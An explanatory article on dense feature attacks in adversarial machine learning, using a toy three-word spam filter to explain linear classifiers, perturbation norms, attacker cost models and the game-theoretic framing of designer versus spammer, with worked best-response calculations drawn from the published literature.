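# Dense feature attacks in adversarial classification

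## Classifiers whose inputs are chosen by an opponent

A dense feature attack is a model of an opponent who tries to get a malicious input past a classifier. The opponent may change every measured property of the input, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The model belongs to adversarial classification, the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers under deliberate attack. The field's older examples are spam filters, malware detectors and fraud detection systems, and since about 2014 it has also covered neural networks that recognise images. Researchers use the model to predict what an attacker will do to a given classifier and to train classifiers that withstand the attack. Both uses require some terms from machine learning, geometry and game theory.

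### A filter that adds up words

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Its input is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the email. In a spam filter, most features record how often a word occurs, or just whether it occurs. Real filters use many features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, built a dictionary from 5,000 emails and kept the 200 terms that best separated spam from legitimate mail. The example here uses only three features, the counts of "prize", "free" and "meeting". An email with four occurrences of "prize", two of "free" and none of "meeting" becomes the vector x = (4, 2, 0).

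A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias:

g(x) = w·x + b

The total g(x) is the score. A word with a positive weight counts as evidence of spam, and a word with a negative weight counts as evidence of legitimate mail. Suppose the weights are w = (1, 0.5, −1) and the bias is −1. The email then scores 4×1 + 2×0.5 + 0×(−1) − 1 = 4. The threshold is zero: a positive score means spam, so the filter blocks this message. (A designer who would rather let some spam through than lose real mail can make b more negative, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.)

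Some linear classifiers also turn the score into a probability. The usual method is logistic regression, which passes the score through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))) (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 4 gives about 0.98.

Linear classifiers are very simple, but people rely on them. Demontis and colleagues point out that SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, is linear. Linear classifiers also suit phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and processing time.

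### How training sets the weights

Training starts from a collection of emails that people have already labelled, y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail. An algorithm then searches for the w and b that make the total loss over this collection small, where the loss of one email is a number for how badly its score fits its label. Two losses matter for what follows:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

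logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−y·g(x)))

Both losses depend on the product y·g(x), which is positive when the score has the right sign. The hinge loss, used by the support vector machine (SVM), is zero when this product is at least 1 and grows linearly as the product falls below 1. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the sigmoid assigns to the correct label, so it never reaches zero. For the spam email with score 4, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.02. If the same email had scored −3, the losses would have been 4 and about 3.05.

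Minimising the loss alone tends to produce weights that fit accidents of the training collection and do badly on new mail, which is the problem of overfitting. The standard remedy is to add a regulariser, a penalty r on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, write the whole training problem for the hinge loss as

minimise over w and b: r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

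where the sum runs over the training emails. The usual r is some norm of w, that is, some measure of its length. There are several norms to choose from, and the choice matters a good deal once somebody attacks the filter.

### What the spammer does to this

A filter's small loss on old emails is a reason to trust it with new ones only if both come from the same source. Formally, the training data and future data must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, call this condition the key to designing a successful traditional learning system and note that security applications typically violate it.

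Suppose the spammer writes "pr1ze" for "prize" in three of the four places and adds a few lines of office chatter in which "meeting" occurs four times. The features are now (1, 2, 4) and the score is 1 + 1 − 4 − 1 = −3. The sigmoid converts this to a 5% probability of spam, down from 98%, so the message reaches the inbox with its offer intact. The vector of changes, here δ = (−3, 0, 4), is called the perturbation.

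Spammers have long used both tricks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on the problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool linear filters while leaving the text readable. In 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures in random noise, much as websites distort letters to keep bots out.

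Occasional retraining can help a spam filter cope when mail changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. A spammer's changes are harder to handle because they depend on the filter. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) describes how data change in response to a classifier's deployment, so their distribution no longer matches that of the training data. Retraining on the latest spam produces new weights, and the spammer then adapts to those. Biggio and Roli call this approach reactive. They recommend that designers model the attacker and simulate the attack before releasing a classifier, and a dense feature attack is one such model.

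The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input after training and leaves the weights as they are. A spammer who can get messages into the training data can also corrupt the weights, which is called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a poisoning attack by Huang and colleagues on SpamBayes, a filter that works from word counts. Training on the attack messages raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary. A filter trained this way blocks legitimate mail, and its owner may well switch it off.

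The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction, with poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. Older papers often call poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory". Backdoor attacks need both kinds of access, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs that are meant to get through. Dense feature attacks are evasion attacks, as are nearly all the attacks relevant to them. Evasion is also easier. Zhou and colleagues observe that tampering with training data often takes special privileges, whereas anyone can disguise an email.

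### How large is an edit?

A spammer who could rewrite a message without limit would beat any filter, at the price of no longer sending spam. To say anything useful about evasion one has to measure the size of the perturbation, and there are four common measures. The simplest is the number of features that changed. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. For δ = (−3, 0, 4) these come to:

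- features changed: 2
- ℓ1 norm: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7
- ℓ2 norm: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5
- ℓ∞ norm: 4

(The count is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double it. Many papers write it as ℓ0 anyway.)

Another edit, δ = (0, 0, 7), leaves "prize" and "free" alone and adds "meeting" seven times. It lowers the score by 7, as the first edit did, but changes only one feature, and all three norms are 7. A spammer minimizing the number of changed features therefore prefers the second edit, one minimizing Euclidean length prefers the first, and one minimizing the ℓ1 norm has no preference. This comparison shows most of the difference between dense and sparse attacks.

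The effect of an edit on the score is simple, because the classifier is linear: g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ. The original message drops out, and what remains to ask is how large w·δ can get when δ has size at most 1. The answer is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖* = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Say that the ℓ∞ norm measures the edit, so that every count may move by one. The best the spammer can do is to remove one "prize", remove one "free" and add one "meeting", and the score changes by

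1×(−1) + 0.5×(−1) + (−1)×1 = −2.5

The size of this change, 2.5, is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. The definition takes a maximum and the spammer wants to lower the score, but this makes no difference because δ and −δ have the same size. Conversely, if the ℓ1 norm measures the edit, a one-unit edit changes the score most when all of it goes to a word with the largest absolute weight. The score then moves by 1, the ℓ∞ norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and for w it equals √(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.5.

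For an edit δ of any size, w·δ is at most ‖δ‖ times ‖w‖*. El Ghaoui's *Dual Norm* presents this inequality as a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. We can quickly judge how efficient an edit is by comparing the change in score with this bound. The spammer's first edit, which had Euclidean length 5, moved the score by 7, close to the maximum of 5×1.5 = 7.5 for an edit of that length.

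### The designer and the spammer as players

Game theory suits this problem because each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The players here are the designer of the filter, usually called "the learner" in the literature, and the spammer. In practice the designer chooses among all possible weights and the spammer among all possible perturbations, but two actions each are enough to show the ideas. The table lists the designer's payoff first and uses invented numbers.

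| | Spammer sends plain spam | Spammer disguises it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer releases a lenient filter | 3, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Designer releases a strict filter | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

Both filters stop plain spam, but the strict one also blocks some legitimate mail, so the designer loses a point. Disguised spam gets past the lenient filter, but the strict one stops most of it, wasting the spammer's effort to disguise it.

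A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. The spammer's best response to the lenient filter is disguise, and the designer's best response to disguise is the strict filter. The spammer's best response to the strict filter is plain spam, and the designer's best response to plain spam is the lenient filter. Two players who only react to each other's last move will repeat this cycle forever, which makes the game a simple model of the arms race between spammers and filter designers.

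A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. No cell of the table has this property, so both players randomize in the only equilibrium. The designer releases the lenient filter with probability 1/3, and the spammer sends plain spam with probability 3/4. The designer gets 1.75 on average.

Nash equilibrium is the usual solution for a simultaneous game, in which neither player knows the other's choice when moving. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, responds after seeing it. Suppose that the designer leads and has to pick one of the two filters. The lenient filter earns the designer −2 because the spammer responds with disguise, while the strict filter earns 2 because it makes disguise pointless. The designer therefore picks the strict filter and does better than in the simultaneous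 game, even though the spammer now knows which filter it is.

The realistic order of play depends on what the attacker can find out. Benfield and colleagues make the designer the leader, arguing that the filter is already in place when the spammer starts to edit. Their choice is supported by the fact that a spammer can probe a filter by sending it messages. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that Lowd and Meek's probing method needed only a few thousand queries to find an evading message within 17% of the lowest possible cost. By contrast, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) prefers Nash equilibrium for attackers who cannot have perfect information about the classifier. The disagreement matters less in that paper's game, because the designer's strategy guards against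 the worst case under either order of play.

The modeller must also choose the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes the mathematics much easier because the designer can minimise the worst possible loss. But it also assumes that the attacker only wants to do damage. Brückner and Scheffer, whose argument Benfield and colleagues repeat, object that this is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to make money from phished account details rather than cause as many filter mistakes as possible. The table above is a general-sum game for a similar reason, since the effort that the spammer wastes on a disguise doesn't benefit the designer. The same applies whenever changing features lowers the attacker's own payoff, as it does in a dense feature attack.

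## What a dense feature attack is and how its cost is measured

The term "dense feature attack" comes from Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), who criticized the idea in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*. They used it for what they described as the standard assumption until then, that the adversary can change all of a classifier's features at will, at "a cost proportional to the size of 'attack'". They argued that a spammer changes only a few features, because the message must still work as spam for the person who reads it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018) repeat the definition almost word for word in a later journal article, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*.

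In a dense feature attack, the attacker may change any or all of the features, and larger changes cost more. A spammer, for example, may alter the count of every word in the filter's dictionary within a single message. The definition doesn't determine how many features the spammer changes, which also depends on the filter's weights and the exact form of the cost. If a spammer may edit all three counts in the example filter, with a cost for every edit, and just adds "meeting" seven times, that is still a dense feature attack, although only one feature changed. The name can be confusing because mathematicians call a vector dense when most of its entries are non-zero.

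The literature uses "dense" and "sparse" inconsistently. Demontis and colleagues take the terms from Wang and colleagues, but they call an attack dense if its cost is measured by the ℓ2 norm and sparse if it is measured by the ℓ1 norm, because an ℓ2 cost tends to produce many changes and an ℓ1 cost few. Under the 2014 wording, both attacks would be dense, since both attackers may change any feature and the cost depends on the size of the change. It seems safest to use "dense feature attack" for the assumption that these two conditions hold, and to name the norm whenever the number of changed features matters.

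### A price for each change

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave an early and very general version of the price. The cost of turning an input x into x′ is a sum over features:

W(x, x′) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is the cost of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and leaving a feature unchanged costs nothing. The modeller sets these costs separately for each feature. Replacing "prize" with "award" could cost 1 and replacing "free" with "complimentary" could cost 3, if the second swap loses more customers. For their defence, Dalvi and colleagues require only that every actual change have a positive cost and that changing a value directly never cost more than changing it through an intermediate value. Adding a word may therefore cost less than removing it.

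The spammer weighs this cost against the gain from getting past the filter. Dalvi and colleagues call this gain ΔU_A, the difference between what a spam email earns if it gets through and what it earns if the filter stops it. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost edit that gets the message through and makes it only if it costs less than ΔU_A. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged. For example, Dalvi and colleagues note that spammers will not modify emails so much that they no longer help to sell the product.

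They tested three ways of measuring cost on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails, with the gain fixed at 20. In the first, each added word costs 1, so the spammer can add up to 20 words. In the second, each added character costs 0.1, so the limit is 200 characters. In the third, the spammer can only swap words for synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, at a cost of 1 per swap. The target was a naive Bayes filter, which is linear because it adds up the evidence from each word. In its most aggressive setting, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails before any attack. Under attack, it missed all 481 with the per-word cost, 477 with the per-character cost, and 408 when the spammer could only swap synonyms.

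These cost functions restrict which changes the attacker can make. A spammer who can only add words cannot delete "prize", and one who can only use synonyms cannot add office chatter. The framework represents a forbidden change as one with infinite cost. One theorem in the paper covers the extreme case, in which every change costs either one unit or infinitely much. In a dense feature attack, the attacker may change any feature, so every change must have a finite cost.

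Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer has complete information, which includes the filter's features and probabilities and both players' costs and payoffs. They also assume that the spammer believes the designer has not prepared for an attack. They concede that real opponents are unlikely to know so much, but think that each side can usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

### Linear costs

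The assumption of complete information drew an objection within a year. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic and gave their spammer much less to work with. They also simplified the cost:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The vector xᵃ is the base instance, the email that would make the best sales pitch if no filter existed. Each aᵢ is a positive number, the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek expect the product's name to have a larger aᵢ than most other words, because removing it weakens the pitch more.

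Suppose one unit of change costs 3 for "prize", 1 for "free" and 0.5 for "meeting". Removing "prize" three times and adding "meeting" four times then costs 3×3 + 4×0.5 = 11. Adding "meeting" seven times lowers the score by the same 7 points but costs 3.5. If all three unit costs are 1, which Lowd and Meek call a uniform linear cost, the total cost is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation.

Under a linear cost, the spammer's losses from each change add up. Adding the word "meeting" for the tenth time hurts the pitch as much as adding it the first time, and deleting "prize" does the same damage whether or not "free" is still there. Adding a word also costs as much as removing it. These assumptions are somewhat crude for sales copy, but they let the modeller use only one number per feature.

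The spammer in this model has one email that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and a private list of the costs aᵢ. The spammer cannot see the filter's weights, but can send test messages and observe whether they are blocked. The goal is to find an accepted message whose cost is as close as possible to the minimum. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters with continuous features, a spammer can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For Boolean features, which record only whether a word occurs, they proved that a spammer with uniform costs can always find an accepted message whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

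In their experiments, the spammer did better than this guarantee. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 Boolean features, and let a simulated spammer add and remove words from lists of 1,000 or 23,000 English words. The typical successful disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list. Dasgupta and Collins report that at least half of the disguises came within 17% of the lowest cost, but the search took more than the few thousand queries they mention. The median ranged from about 9,000 queries with 1,000 random words to 261,000 with the longest list. Those figures leave out the runs in which the search found no useful word to start from, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

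Lowd and Meek deliberately restricted the word lists, reasoning that a real spammer could neither guess nor directly manipulate most of the 290,000 features. Although their cost function allows changes to any feature, the spammer in their experiment could change only about 8% of them.

### Euclidean costs

Later games often square the changes. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model a spammer who responds to a released filter, and they measure the cost of turning n training emails xᵢ into new versions x′ᵢ by

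(1/n)·Σᵢ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂²

which is half the average squared Euclidean distance. (They treat everyone who sends email, honest or not, as one player, so the sum runs over legitimate mail too.)

Under a squared cost, changing one word count by t units costs the spammer t²/2, so the first unit costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the tenth 9.5. Adding ten different words once each costs 5 in total, while adding one word ten times costs 50. Under a uniform linear cost, both edits would cost 10. A squared cost therefore describes a reader who barely notices small changes, even many of them, but objects strongly to one large change.

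Demontis and colleagues give the example of someone disguising an image, who may prefer to change many or even all pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, rather than a few pixels drastically, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise. They measure the cost as the Euclidean distance, without squaring it. In one demonstration, they altered images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Their Euclidean limit of 250 allows every pixel to shift by about 9 brightness levels at once, but does not quite allow a single pixel to go from black to white. Their ℓ1 limit of 2,000 allows seven pixels to go from black to white, or all 784 to shift by about 2.5 levels each.

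For spam, the case for a squared cost is weaker, and it is probably popular partly because it is mathematically convenient. A squared cost is smooth and grows faster than any linear benefit, so for a given filter the spammer in Brückner and Scheffer's game has exactly one best edit in feature space. They use this to turn a generally intractable problem into one for which standard software can find a local optimum. This step works only if the spammer can reach every point in the feature space, so the freedom to change all features is a condition of the theorem and need not describe actual spammers. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point to this requirement when they note that few methods exist for making classifiers robust to evasion when features are binary. With word counts as features, an unrestricted space would include emails that contain "prize" −2 times or "meeting" 0.3 times.

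Binary features also remove most of the difference between these costs. Every change to a 0/1 feature has size 1, so the ℓ1 norm, the squared Euclidean distance and the number of changed features are all equal. The Euclidean distance is the square root of that number, so it ranks edits in the same order. If every feature costs the same to change, the attacker's cost depends only on how many features are changed, whichever of these measures the modeller uses. This matters for interpreting the experiments, since Lowd and Meek's filters, the spam test of Demontis and colleagues, and the two word-adding scenarios of Dalvi and colleagues all used Boolean features.

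### Is the cost proportional to the size?

Read literally, a proportional cost doubles when the attack doubles. Suppose that a spammer removes one "prize" and adds two "meetings", and then doubles the edit by removing two and adding four:

| Cost | Original edit (−1, 0, 2) | Doubled edit (−2, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ1 norm | 3 | 6 |
| ℓ2 norm | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Squared ℓ2 norm | 5 | 20 |

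If an attacker doubles every feature change, the norms double, as does any linear cost with fixed weights. The squared cost quadruples, and the count of changed features stays the same. The costs that Dalvi and colleagues assign need not follow any such rule, since replacing a word with a synonym costs 1 however far the meaning drifts. If "proportional" is meant strictly, the definition excludes the squared cost of Brückner and Scheffer, whose spammer otherwise fits it. A looser reading, in which the cost only has to grow with the size of the change, fits the literature better.

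Whether this looseness matters depends on how the cost enters the attacker's decision. The plain and squared Euclidean costs rank edits in the same order, and a limit of 5 on the length is equivalent to a limit of 25 on its square. The two costs lead to different choices when the attacker trades cost against benefit. Suppose the spammer scales the edit that removes three "prizes" and adds four "meetings" by a factor t, so that the score falls by 7t and the length of the edit is 5t. If the spammer gains one point for each point the score falls and loses one for each unit of length, the payoff is 7t − 5t = 2t. This keeps rising with t, so only the supply of words to delete limits the edit. If the spammer instead loses half the squared length, the payoff is 7t − 12.5t², which is highest at t = 0.28, a small edit that lowers the score by about 2.

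### Budget, penalty and gain

The filter still blocks the last spammer's email after its score falls from 4 to 2. The example includes cost in the attacker's decision as a penalty. Other ways of including the same costs can predict quite different behaviour.

With a penalty, the form Brückner and Scheffer use, the attacker minimises a loss plus a multiple of the cost. The loss falls as the filter's output becomes more favourable to the attacker. The multiple, which someone has to choose, sets how much preserving the message matters relative to fooling the filter. Because the loss functions in Brückner and Scheffer's main result are smooth, lowering the score reduces the loss even if the score stays above the threshold, so the attacker may settle for a change that fails to fool the filter.

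A budget works differently. Demontis and colleagues let the attacker choose the input with the lowest possible score among all those within a distance d_max of the original:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The spammer can make changes up to the budget without penalty but cannot exceed it. Suppose every change of one unit has a cost of 1 and the budget is 7. The spammer will use the whole budget and lower the score from 4 to −3, although four units would have been enough to reach the threshold. With a budget of 3, the score can only fall to 1. In the model, the spammer still makes those three changes, even though they don't change the classification.

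Dalvi and colleagues' spammer never wastes effort like this. With the same prices, the cheapest successful edit costs 4, so the spammer makes only that edit if the gain is above 4 and otherwise makes none. Lowd and Meek's spammer also looks for the cheapest successful edit but has no gain to compare it with, so it makes that edit whatever the cost.

There is a simple link between gains and budgets, which Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, work out for data such as bank transactions. Their attacker goes ahead only if the gain g from the altered input x′ exceeds its cost c by at least a margin τ:

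g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the alterations do not affect the gain, then g(x′) = g(x) and the condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which gives each input its own budget. With a margin of $20, a fraudster could spend up to $180 on disguising a $200 transaction and up to $1,980 on disguising a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues found that defences that assume the same budget for every input can leave a classifier less robust against attackers who care about profit. The condition no longer sets a fixed budget for each input when the alterations change the gain, for instance when the fraudster gets past the detector by altering the amount.

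Kireev and colleagues also describe how researchers largely replaced the attacker's costs with limits on a norm after discovering that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. These limits were meant to keep the change invisible, which makes little sense for a table of transactions. No norm measures the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, and nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible. Yet switching phones certainly costs the fraudster something. The classifier's designer needs only a lower bound on that cost, because a classifier that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands attackers with higher ones.

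### Was it the standard assumption?

Wang and colleagues made their claim about all of adversarial learning. In 2018, Yin and colleagues narrowed it to studies that model the problem as a game. Even the narrower claim has clear exceptions, some published several years before Wang and colleagues' paper.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, set up a game in which the opponent can only delete features, and at most K of them per input. Deleting a feature sets it to zero. The limit is necessary, they explain, because an opponent who could delete everything would leave the classifier with no access to the true data. Nothing else restrains the opponent, since a deletion carries no price. The designer chooses weights to minimise the worst-case hinge loss, which for each input is

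max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s)

where s is the largest amount by which K deletions can reduce y·g(x). In the example email, "prize" contributes 4 to the score, "free" contributes 1, and "meeting" contributes nothing because it does not occur. With K = 1 the opponent deletes "prize" and the score drops from 4 to 0, which is just low enough to pass. With K = 2 it drops to −1. Adding "meeting" is not a legal move, and erasing four mentions of a word counts the same as erasing one.

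This game departs from both parts of the dense assumption. It is meant to cover features deleted by spammers as well as those lost to dead camera pixels and failed sensors. K does not have to be small. In tests on handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, depart from the assumption in another way. Their attacker may change every feature of a malicious input, but a separate bound on each feature takes the place of a price. In the free-range attack, the bounds depend on the smallest value lⱼ and the largest value uⱼ that feature j can take:

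C·(lⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C·(uⱼ − xⱼ)

The constant C lies between 0 and 1 and sets how aggressive the attack is. At 0 the attacker can't change any feature, and at 1 the attacker can set every feature to any value in its range. If word counts run from 0 to 10 and C is 0.5, a spammer whose email contains the word "prize" four times can remove up to two occurrences or add up to three.

The restrained attack starts from the idea that a malicious input loses its usefulness as it moves. The attacker picks a target t that looks innocent, such as the average legitimate email, and each feature may move only towards its target value, by at most

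c·(1 − k·|tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|))·|tⱼ − xⱼ|

where c and k again lie between 0 and 1. A larger k stands for an attacker who is less willing to sacrifice usefulness. Suppose the target has one "prize", the spam has four, and c is 1. The gap is 3 and the fraction is 3/5, so the spammer can remove up to 2.1 "prizes" if k is 0.5, and up to 1.2 if k is 1. On raw word counts the formula has an odd consequence. Whenever the current or the target count is zero, the fraction equals 1, and with k = 1 the feature cannot move at all. Such a spammer can neither add a word that the message lacks nor remove one that is absent from the target, though these are the two oldest tricks in the trade.

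The restrained attack is similar in motivation to a dense feature attack, because Zhou and colleagues explain its bounds as the result of a cost. It is formally different because changes within the bounds have no cost, and changing one word less does not allow a bigger change to another.

In these exceptions, the games of Globerson and Roweis and of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker wants only to maximise the designer's loss, as in a zero-sum game. An attack cost does not fit naturally into such a game, because any cost to the attacker would count as a gain for the designer. The modeller therefore has to restrain the attacker by limiting the available moves. Brückner and Scheffer already cited a group of such worst-case games in 2011, including some with feature deletion and some that confine each input to a box. The later survey by Zhou and colleagues presents deletion, the free-range and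 restrained attacks, and the Stackelberg games with costs as alternatives, without treating any of them as the standard.

The claim is much more accurate for games in which the attacker has their own payoff. Dalvi and colleagues and Brückner and Scheffer both let the attacker change any feature in principle and assign a cost to the changes. Lowd and Meek do the same, although they study an attacker's search problem, which is not strictly a game. The dense feature attack was the usual assumption in this part of the literature by 2014, if "proportional" only means that bigger changes cost more. "Standard" was too strong a word for adversarial learning as a whole, or even for all its games.

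## The attacker's best response to a linear classifier

If the classifier is linear and a norm measures the cost, the attacker's best response is a formula short enough to evaluate by hand. Suppose the attacker knows the weights w and wants the smallest perturbation that brings the score g(x) down to zero, where the input just passes. Since w·δ cannot exceed ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of the weights, removing the whole score takes a perturbation of size at least

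g(x) / ‖w‖*

For each of the three norms, some perturbation of exactly this size is enough to evade the classifier, so this is the minimum size the attacker needs. The minimum grows with the score and shrinks as the weights get larger. Which features the attacker should change depends on the norm.

### The cheapest evasion under each norm

Take a classifier with weights w = (4, 3, 0) and a malicious input with score 10.

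Under the ℓ2 norm this is a problem in geometry. The inputs with score zero form a plane (a hyperplane, if there are more than three features), and the shortest way from a point to a plane is perpendicular to it. The weight vector points in just that direction. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, derives the attack as a projection onto the plane:

δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₂²)·w

The factor is 10/25 = 0.4, so the attack is (−1.6, −1.2, 0), which moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The attack lowers the score by 4×1.6 + 3×1.2 = 10 and has length 2.

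The ℓ∞ norm has kinks, so setting a derivative to zero does not work. Chan starts instead from the lower bound, here g(x)/‖w‖₁, and then guesses a perturbation that attains it:

δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖₁)·sign(w)

The function sign(w) turns positive weights into 1 and negative weights into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The absolute weights add up to 7, so the first two features each fall by 10/7, or about 1.43.

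Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker lowers the first feature by 2.5 and changes nothing else. Lowd and Meek give the reason for linear costs in general: whatever reduction another feature offers, the attacker can get it more cheaply from the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. (If several features tie for first place, the attacker can split the change among them in any way.)

All three attacks bring the score to zero. The table gives the size of each in all three norms.

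| Attack | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest in ℓ1: (−2.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cheapest in ℓ2: (−1.6, −1.2, 0) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cheapest in ℓ∞: (−1.43, −1.43, 0) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

The attacks differ because the norms penalize a further small change differently. With an ℓ1 penalty, the added penalty is the same however far a feature has already moved, so the attacker can keep changing the one feature that affects the score most per unit of change. With a Euclidean penalty, squared or not, the added penalty rises as the feature moves. The attacker therefore spreads the change across features until a further small change in the score would add the same penalty whichever feature produced it. This happens when the changes are proportional to the weights. With an ℓ∞ penalty, only the largest change counts, so once the first feature has moved by 1.43, the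 second can move just as far without adding to the penalty.

The same reasoning applies when features have different costs, but the best attack changes. Suppose changing the first feature by one unit costs 4 and changing either of the others by one unit costs 1. The weight-to-cost ratios of the first two features are then 1 and 3, so an attacker with a linear cost switches to the second feature and lowers it by 3.33, at a cost of 3.33 compared with 10 for using the first. If the same unit costs multiply squared changes instead, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight divided by its unit cost, and the attack becomes (−0.77, −2.31, 0).

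### Features without weight

None of these attacks changes the third feature. Its weight is zero, so changing it would not affect the score, and under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms it would make the attack larger. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker could change it by up to 1.43 without making the attack larger, but would gain nothing. The attack is therefore dense only over the features the classifier uses. If a spam filter gives weight to 50 of the 50,000 words in its dictionary, even a spammer whose changes are measured by the ℓ2 norm has reason to change at most 50 word counts.

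Dalvi and colleagues include this in their game. The designer pays to measure each feature and may leave some unmeasured, and the attacker then ignores those. Measurement costs almost nothing in spam filtering, but they mention counter-terrorism as a field where it can take many staff and expensive equipment.

Demontis and colleagues' label of "dense" for ℓ2 attacks fits only if most weights are nonzero, and some training methods are designed to set most of them to zero. Even when an attack changes many features, they do not all contribute equally. Under an ℓ2 cost, a feature whose weight is a hundredth of the largest moves a hundredth as far as the feature with the largest weight and contributes a ten-thousandth as much to the fall in the score.

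### How far the attacker goes

So far the attacker has moved only as far as the decision boundary. An attacker with a fixed budget moves in the same direction, but the budget sets the distance. Chan (2020) shows in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* that an attacker with a Euclidean budget η chooses the perturbation −η·w/‖w‖₂. In the example, a budget of 3 lowers the score by 15, from 10 to −5. If a penalty on the perturbation's size replaces the budget, the attacker also has to choose how far to move.

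Consider first a gain of one unit for every point by which the score falls, with a squared penalty. The attacker maximises

−w·δ − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂²

where λ sets how heavily the cost counts. The derivative with respect to δ is −w − λδ, and setting it to zero gives

δ = −w/λ

With λ = 4 the attack is (−1, −0.75, 0), which lowers the score by ‖w‖₂²/λ = 6.25. The input's final score is 3.75, so the classifier still blocks it. The attacker would need a λ of 2.5 or less to get through.

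The shift does not depend on the original score. Every malicious input receives the same one, including inputs that will be blocked anyway and inputs that would have passed unchanged. This makes the attack easier for a designer to anticipate during training, but a spammer would have little reason to alter either kind of message.

Brückner and Scheffer prove more generally that, for any attacker's loss that is convex and smooth in the score, a squared Euclidean cost leads to a shift along w, and the loss affects only the length of the shift. They examine two losses. The linear loss gives the constant shift above. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(g(x))), levels off once the score is well below zero, and gives the response δ = −(p/λ)·w, where p is the sigmoid of the score after the attack. For λ = 4 and the same weights, an input with score 10 drops by 6.12 points, nearly as much as with the linear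 loss. An input with score 1 drops by 1.86, and one with score −5, which already passes, drops by only 0.04.

In Brückner and Scheffer's spam experiment with this loss, the simulated sender made an average of 32 word changes per spam message at the lowest penalty they report, and fewer than 2 at a penalty 256 times as high. They describe the relationship as inversely proportional, but the number of changes fell only about 19-fold. With fixed weights and a linear gain, the length of the perturbation would have fallen 256-fold. The comparison is loose because the logistic gain changes the response and the designer also chose new weights for each penalty.

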